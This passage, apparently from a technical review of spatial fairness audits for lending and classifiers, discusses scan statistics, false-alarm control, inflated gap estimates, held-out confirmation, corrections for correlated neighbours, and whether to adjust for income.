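It is less clear how the combined results controlled false alarms. The written procedure uses one threshold for all 40 grids, so with a fair model the chance of flagging any candidate is at most 1%. But the results section describes pooling the candidates flagged in each grid, and it is unclear whether grids had their own thresholds. If each one did, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 40%. It would be about 33% if the grids were independent, and lower in practice because they overlap.

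The reported power can't settle the question, because pooling detects unfairness whenever any one grid does and so would have the highest power under either scheme. Every simulated data set also contained unfairness, so the experiments did not measure false alarms. Anyone reusing the method should check that the code takes the maximum over all the grids.

Lettich and colleagues know that the combined list is too broad. They suggest using it only to decide whether unfairness exists, then using the coarse grids to find the general area and the finer ones to narrow it down. They tried this on one randomly chosen data set without looking at the answer and found three areas, which roughly covered the regions of the two affected groups. The flagged areas also included other places where the affected people often stopped, which the researchers count as a success. That is generous, because stopping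 in those places had nothing to do with how the simulation assigned unfair decisions, and an auditor who named them would send investigators to the wrong places.

For future work, they suggest using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to choose which candidates to report. It has already been used to choose cluster sizes for spatial scans. A simpler first step would be to keep only the highest-scoring candidate among those that share many members, though they did not test this.

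### Why the gap in a named region is too large

Even when the audit names the right region, it usually exaggerates the gap. Suppose a region of 400 people has a true approval rate eight points below the 62% elsewhere. In a search of 2,000 regions with a Bonferroni correction, the observed gap has to reach 10.2 points to be significant, so the audit names this region only if chance adds at least 2.2 points to its gap. This happens about 18% of the time, and the reported gap then averages 11.6 points.

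The exaggeration shrinks as the evidence gets stronger. If the true gap is 16 points, the region passes 99% of the time and the reported gap averages 16.1. So there is little reason to doubt the gap in the northern Californian cell, but more to doubt one that only just passed.

Picking the worst of several similar regions further inflates the estimated gap. If ten separate regions of 400 people all have the same true gap, the largest observed gap will exceed it by 3.7 points on average. Choosing the best-fitting boundary has a similar effect, because that boundary tends to take in a few extra refusals by chance.

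### Confirming the finding on people the search did not use

The auditor can avoid this by splitting the data at random, searching only one part, and writing down the chosen regions and the direction of each gap before looking at the held-out part. The held-out people played no role in choosing the regions, so chance is as likely to shrink their gaps as to enlarge them. Zhang and Neill found smaller errors in their held-out half for this reason.

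An ordinary two-group permutation test is enough for the held-out people because the region is fixed in advance, so the auditor doesn't need to take a maximum over thousands of candidates. If the auditor carries ten regions forward, they apply Holm's correction for ten tests instead of correcting for 2,000.

Splitting the data costs power, but how much depends on what the auditor asks of the search half. These are the gaps that each plan detects with 80% power in a region of 400 people, when the auditor searches 2,000 regions for low approval rates at the 5% level:

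| Plan | Detectable gap |
|---|---|
| Search all the data | 11.9 points |
| Require significance in one half, then confirm in the other | 16.8 points |
| Pick the ten worst regions in one half, then test only those in the other | 13.1 points |

The middle plan is wasteful because the region has to be significant after the full correction for 2,000 tests, with only 200 people. The last plan doesn't need a significant result in the search half, since the held-out test controls false alarms by itself. The calculation uses a Bonferroni correction for the ten tests and assumes that the regions don't overlap. If they do, the auditor should pick ten that are well apart, or all ten may cover the same neighbourhood. An extra 1.2 points seems acceptable in return for an honest estimate of the gap.

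That estimate will be imprecise. With 200 held-out people in the region, the 95% interval extends about seven points either way. The auditor should report the estimate for all ten regions, including those that were not confirmed. Reporting only the confirmed ones would bring back some of the exaggeration, because a region is more likely to be confirmed when chance has enlarged its gap again in the held-out data.

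All applications from one person or household should go into the same half, because otherwise the two halves are not independent. The auditor should split the data only once, because trying several splits and keeping the most striking result is another search. If the classifier has not changed, its later decisions can serve as the held-out sample. The search can then use all of the current data, but the auditor has to wait for those decisions to confirm the result.

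Testing on a held-out sample doesn't correct for a badly chosen comparison group. In the ten-district example, each half of the data has 2,500 applications per district, and the nine ordinary districts look favoured by 4.4 points in both halves. All nine would pass the held-out test at about 4.2 standard deviations, so the auditor has to choose the comparison group before running the test.

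## Separating unfairness from accepted differences between places

A gap between a region and a sensible comparison group may have an innocent explanation even after an auditor confirms it on held-out people. For example, if the region's applicants earn less than others, a lender that treats applicants with the same income alike will refuse a larger share of them, and the gap will appear in the held-out data too.

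Shuffling decisions over the whole map produces maps with no geographic pattern beyond chance, so the test makes no allowance for differences in applicants' finances between places. On the mortgage map, the test showed that approval rates vary from place to place, but it could not show whether the bank or the applicants' finances were responsible.

A fair system can break the assumption in two ways. Applicants in different places may differ on average, for example in income or flood risk. Neighbours may also share unrecorded influences, such as the closure of a large employer, so that an applicant is more likely to be refused when others nearby are refused.

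### Why correlated neighbours cause false alarms

Suppose the decisions for any two applicants in the same region have a correlation of $\rho$. With $n$ applicants and an approval rate of $r$, the variance of the region's observed rate is

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

Shuffling scatters the neighbours over the map, which destroys the correlation and leaves only the first factor. The shuffled gaps and their maxima are then too small.

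Even a tiny correlation between decisions in the same region can cause many false alarms. In a region of 400 people with a 62% approval rate, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the observed rate from 2.4 percentage points to 5.4. Local conditions would produce this correlation if they made true approval rates vary by about five points between regions. An auditor who ignores it and tests one such region at the 5% level has a 38% chance of a false alarm.

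Searching many cells makes the problem worse. If decisions are independent, a large cell reaches the mortgage map's threshold of 9.6 once in 85,000 times. If decisions within a cell have a correlation of 0.01, a cell of 400 people reaches it about once in 20 times, so a map with 100 such cells almost always contains at least one that does. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the same correlation makes the standard deviation 6.4 times as large as under independence in a region of 4,000 people, compared with 2.2 times in a cell of 400.

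Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic*, prove a similar result for counts of disease cases. They keep the scan's score but change how the maps are simulated. They set aside the apparent clusters, fit a model in which neighbouring areas are correlated to the remaining data, simulate maps from it, and repeat until the clusters stop changing. The ordinary scan had found a highly significant cluster of brain cancer in New Mexico, but it was no longer significant after this correction. In French chickenpox data, the ordinary scan found a hotspot in almost every time period.

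The remedy assumes that real clusters are rare. If a bank mistreated a large part of the map, the model would learn the mistreatment as ordinary correlation between neighbours.

Comparisons between demographic groups have the same problem when both the group and the outcome cluster in space. *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra, 2021) gives an example with a small map of high-income and low-income tiles. A company picks six tiles for a service without considering income, and an auditor objects if it picks one kind at more than 1.2 times the rate of the other. If the company picks tiles at random, the auditor objects 61% of the time, because only an even split of the six passes. If it has to pick a two-by-three rectangle, the auditor always objects, because every such rectangle on that map has four tiles of one kind and two of the other.

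Majumdar and colleagues point out that existing tests, including the permutation test of DiCiccio and colleagues, assume independent data. They use regression to remove broad geographic patterns from both the outcome and the sensitive attribute before testing whether the two are linked. In simulations where the two were unrelated but each clustered in space, the uncorrected test rejected more than 5% of the time, and the corrected test rejected less often. The correction did not reduce the test's ability to detect real links.

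### Declaring how much variation is acceptable

These remedies estimate from the data how much geographic variation is normal. Jafta and colleagues argue that the outcomes can't settle which variation is *legitimate*, because fair and unfair clustering can look identical. Their protocol requires someone to decide:

1. The regulator, with domain experts and the people affected, declares which features make two people comparable.
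2. The regulator declares how much geographic variation a fair system may show.
3. The auditor models where the protected group lives and how the features vary by location, without using the outcomes.
4. The auditor measures the disparity among comparable people, along with its uncertainty.
5. The auditor simulates outcomes from the declared fair system for the same population and checks whether the real disparity is unusually large.
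6. The auditor reports the verdict with the declarations, the fair benchmark and the uncertainty.

The regulator has to complete the first two steps before anyone examines the outcomes, for the same reason that an auditor has to fix the candidate regions in advance.

For step 2, the protocol represents legitimate variation as a smooth surface made of bumps on an $r \times r$ lattice. With $r = 2$, the surface allows only gradual changes across the whole map. With $r = 3$, the bumps are half a map's width apart, and larger values of $r$ allow finer local differences.

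The disparity measure, which comes from *B-Fair*, is not a regional scan. It compares pairs of people with similar merits, and a pair counts against the system if the person who lives where the protected group is more common gets the worse outcome. The score is

$$T = \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,|\pi_i - \pi_j|\,\Delta_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ measures how similar the two people's merits are, $\pi_i$ is the protected group's estimated share of the population where person $i$ lives, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the pair counts against the system and 0 otherwise. The method is Bayesian. It computes 1,000 plausible values of $T$, to allow for uncertainty about merits and population shares, and bases the verdict on a value near the bottom of that range. The result is one verdict for a whole city, with no indication of which districts are affected.

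Even a fair system scores above zero on average. If two comparable people each have a 50% chance of refusal, there is a 25% chance that the bank refuses only the one in the area with the higher protected share. If the two areas' shares differ by 0.2, the pair adds 0.05 to the sum on average, before weighting. The score expected from a fair system therefore depends on how people are distributed across areas.

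### What happened in the simulated cities

Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 people, about 35% of them in the protected group. In the main scenarios, outcomes clustered for reasons unrelated to merit or group membership. In the unfair cities, living among the protected group also raised the odds of a bad outcome. Moving from an area where the group's share was 20% to one where it was 60% multiplied those odds by about 1.65.

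Some audits knew everyone's true merit and the true population shares, while others had to estimate them, as a real auditor would:

| Audit | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True values known, fair system assumed to show no clustering | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| True values known, threshold borrowed from other cities | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True values known, calibrated on the audited city ($r = 3$) | 6.2% | 43.8% |
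| Values estimated, threshold borrowed from other cities | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Values estimated, calibrated on the audited city ($r = 3$) | 3.4% | 22.4% |

The borrowed threshold came from fair cities without clustering. It fails because clustering unrelated to unfairness sometimes overlaps by chance with where the protected group lives, which raises a fair city's score.

The paper's abstract presents the improvement from 21.0% alongside the small loss of detection, from 27.4% to 22.4%, but the two results come from different audits. When the true values were known, calibration cut detection from 68.4% to 43.8%, although the threshold that produced the higher figure also flagged too many fair cities.

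The borrowed threshold of 0.0441 misclassified two of the cities. City A was fair but scored 0.0468, above the threshold. Its simulated fair outcomes averaged 0.0455, so its score was not unusual (p = 0.31). City B was unfair but scored 0.0405, below the threshold. Its simulated fair outcomes averaged only 0.0363, and calibration flagged it (p = 0.018). Jafta and colleagues picked these cities to illustrate the problem.

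The verdict also depends heavily on the declared surface. With the true values known, the results were:

| Lattice side $r$ | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 11.0% |

No value of $r$ suits every audit, because a coarse surface misses some of the clustering that comes from accepted differences, while a fine one absorbs the unfairness as well. With $r = 3$, the share of fair cities flagged as unfair rose from 5.0% with 400 people to 10.2% with 1,600, because a larger sample makes the surface's slight misfit easier to detect. Jafta and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the results for a coarser and a finer surface.

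Even with a good choice of $r$, the realistic audit found only about one in five unfair cities, so passing it is weak evidence of fairness.

I'm less convinced by how the protocol treats merit. It subtracts the part of each feature that location explains, so someone earning $60,000 where that is typical counts as comparable to someone earning $30,000 where $30,000 is typical. A lender would object that repayment depends on actual income. The simulations can't settle this, because their outcomes depend on merit with the location part already removed.

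An auditor running a regional scan should still declare acceptable variation in advance, try coarser and finer versions, and compute a new threshold for every map rather than reuse the 9.6 from the mortgage audit. The error rates in the tables don't apply to regional scans. A regional scan is also broader, since it can find a badly treated district whether or not the protected group lives there.

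An auditor could combine the two approaches by fitting a smooth surface to the decisions, simulating maps from it, and scanning for regions where the actual decisions depart from it. The scan would mostly find regions smaller than the surface's bumps, because the surface would already fit the differences between larger regions.

### Shuffling among comparable people

When the accepted explanation is something the auditor has recorded, such as income, it is simpler to shuffle decisions only among people who are alike in that respect, just as one can shuffle gender within university departments.

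Suppose a bank approves 80% of high-income applicants and 40% of low-income applicants everywhere. West and East each have 1,000 applicants:

| | High-income applicants | Low-income applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 700 | 300 | 680 (68%) |
| East | 300 | 700 | 520 (52%) |

The 16-point gap is 7.3 standard deviations if the auditor shuffles everyone together. If the auditor shuffles only within each income band, East averages 520 approvals in the shuffled data, the same as its real count, which is what we would expect from a fair bank.

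The score has to change along with the shuffle. If the auditor kept using raw approval rates, every shuffled map would contain a gap of around 16 percentage points between East and West, which would hide smaller, real gaps elsewhere. The score should compare each region's approvals with the number expected from its mix of incomes. East's approvals vary across shuffles with a standard deviation of about nine. If 30 of East's approvals had gone to West applicants in the same income bands, East would be 3.3 standard deviations below its expected number.

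The method stops working when places have too few comparable people. If every low-income applicant lived in East and every high-income applicant in West, no permitted shuffle would move a decision between the districts, and the p-value for comparing them would be 1. Using more attributes to define comparable people has a similar effect, because each group gets smaller. Wide income bands can make an accepted difference look like unfairness, since East's low-income applicants may be poorer than West's.

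With many attributes, the auditor can fit a model that predicts each person's chance of approval, then scan the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted results. Shuffling these residuals is not generally valid because their possible values depend on the prediction. Someone with a predicted chance of 90% has a residual of 0.1 or −0.9, while someone at 50% has 0.5 or −0.5. Simulating new decisions from the predictions and refitting the model each time is better. A badly fitting model can still create a gap by itself, as can poor matching in the Conditional Bias Scan.

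Both approaches account only for differences that the auditor has recorded. Neighbours who share an unrecorded influence remain correlated, so the test can still reject too often.

### Filtering out the correlation first

Ahmed and colleagues deal with correlated neighbours by changing the data before the scan. They estimate how strongly each area's value follows those of its neighbours, subtract that part, and then shuffle and scan what is left:

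$$Y_i^{\text{filtered}} = Y_i - \lambda \sum_j w_{ij} Y_j,$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ define who counts as a neighbour and $\lambda$ measures the strength of the link.

In simulations on 94 French *départements*, the ordinary scan's false alarm rate rose sharply as the correlation increased, while the filtered scan's stayed roughly stable. Choosing the wrong neighbours caused some extra false alarms, but far fewer than ignoring the correlation.

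They also scanned median incomes in 953 Paris census districts. The ordinary scan found five significant clusters, two rich and three poor, and the filtered scan found one rich and one poor. One of the clusters that disappeared covered 95 districts where income averaged €28,323, compared with €36,838 elsewhere.

Those districts are still poor. The filter removes whatever neighbours have in common, which in an audit could include the unfairness. Suppose a lender approves 20 points fewer applicants throughout a large part of a city. With $\lambda = 0.6$, an area surrounded by others with the same shortfall keeps only $20 - 0.6 \times 20 = 8$ points of it. The filter suits an auditor who is looking for isolated problems and believes outcomes spread between neighbours, as infections do. It's a poor choice for detecting redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods because of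 who lives there. The method is also designed for continuous values, so the auditor would have to apply it to scores or area averages instead of yes/no decisions.

### Comparing pairs of similar regions

*Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework* (Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi, 2025) compares pairs of regions instead of comparing each region with the rest of the map. The regions in each pair are alike in legitimate attributes but differ in protected ones, such as two districts with similar incomes and different racial make-up. According to Lettich and colleagues, the framework gives each grid cell separate lists of protected and non-protected attributes, selects the pairs that meet these conditions, and uses a modified version of the Bernoulli score to compare their outcomes.

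Comparing pairs of regions in this way is closer to what most people mean by discrimination than scanning location alone, and the result is easy to explain. But the test has less power, because the comparison group is a single region. If a cell of 400 applicants has an approval rate of 50%, its Bernoulli score is about 11.9 against a large map at 62%, but only 5.9 against one other cell of 400 at 62%. There are also many more comparisons, since the 5,000 cells of the mortgage grid make 12.5 million pairs, though only some would qualify.

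Lettich and colleagues object that the auditor needs expert knowledge to define "similar", and that the framework gives no guidance on cell size. The choice of cell boundaries could still hide unfairness, as on the 16-person map. The framework's paper includes no measurements of how often it detects unfairness or how well it locates it, so there is little basis for comparing it with an ordinary scan.

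### What to adjust for

The case for adjusting for income is that an unadjusted audit of lending partly measures income differences between places. The 16-point gap between East and West came from a bank that applied one rule to everybody. Flagging that bank would give its customers no information about discrimination and could draw attention away from a lender that treats people with the same income differently.

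An accepted attribute may itself carry the effects of discrimination, which is the argument against adjusting for it. Saxena and colleagues cite research showing that houses in majority-black neighbourhoods sell for much less than similar houses elsewhere, and that a neighbourhood's racial composition affected appraised values more in 2015 than in 1980. Mortgage lenders have an obvious reason to consider house value, but an auditor who adjusts for it accepts any refusals that result from those lower valuations.

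Adjustment can also hide discrimination by the bank itself. Suppose a bank ignores income and approves 70% of applicants in West and 50% in East. East is ten points below the overall rate of 60%. If 95% of West's applicants and 5% of East's have high incomes, the overall approval rate is 69% for high-income applicants and 51% for low-income applicants. East's expected rate given its incomes is then 51.9%, so its shortfall after adjustment is only 1.9 points. The adjustment attributes most of East's shortfall to income, even though it came entirely from location. The auditor can catch this by comparing the districts directly within each income band, where the gap is still 20 points.

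Saxena and colleagues think audits of location alone, such as those by Sacharidis and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, have limited practical use because basing decisions on location is not in itself illegal in the United States. They add that these audits rarely check whether reducing geographic gaps helps the protected groups. They propose treating location and race as a joint protected attribute, so that otherwise similar applicants should get similar decisions whatever their race and wherever they live. They argue that an address is nearly unchangeable for low-income families, many of whom can't move even when they could afford to.

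That proposal still leaves open what counts as "similar in other respects". Saxena and colleagues accept that location can carry legitimate information, such as local crime rates in mortgage underwriting. Even if people agreed on which variables to use, they could still disagree about how to define fairness. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (2025), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, applied six common definitions to the same market and reached markedly different conclusions.

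I suggest reporting the gap without adjustment, then adjusted for the attributes that almost everyone accepts, and then for the disputed ones. If a region's gap disappears only when house values are added to the model, the audit report should state that, because readers who distrust the appraisals will draw a different conclusion from those who trust them.
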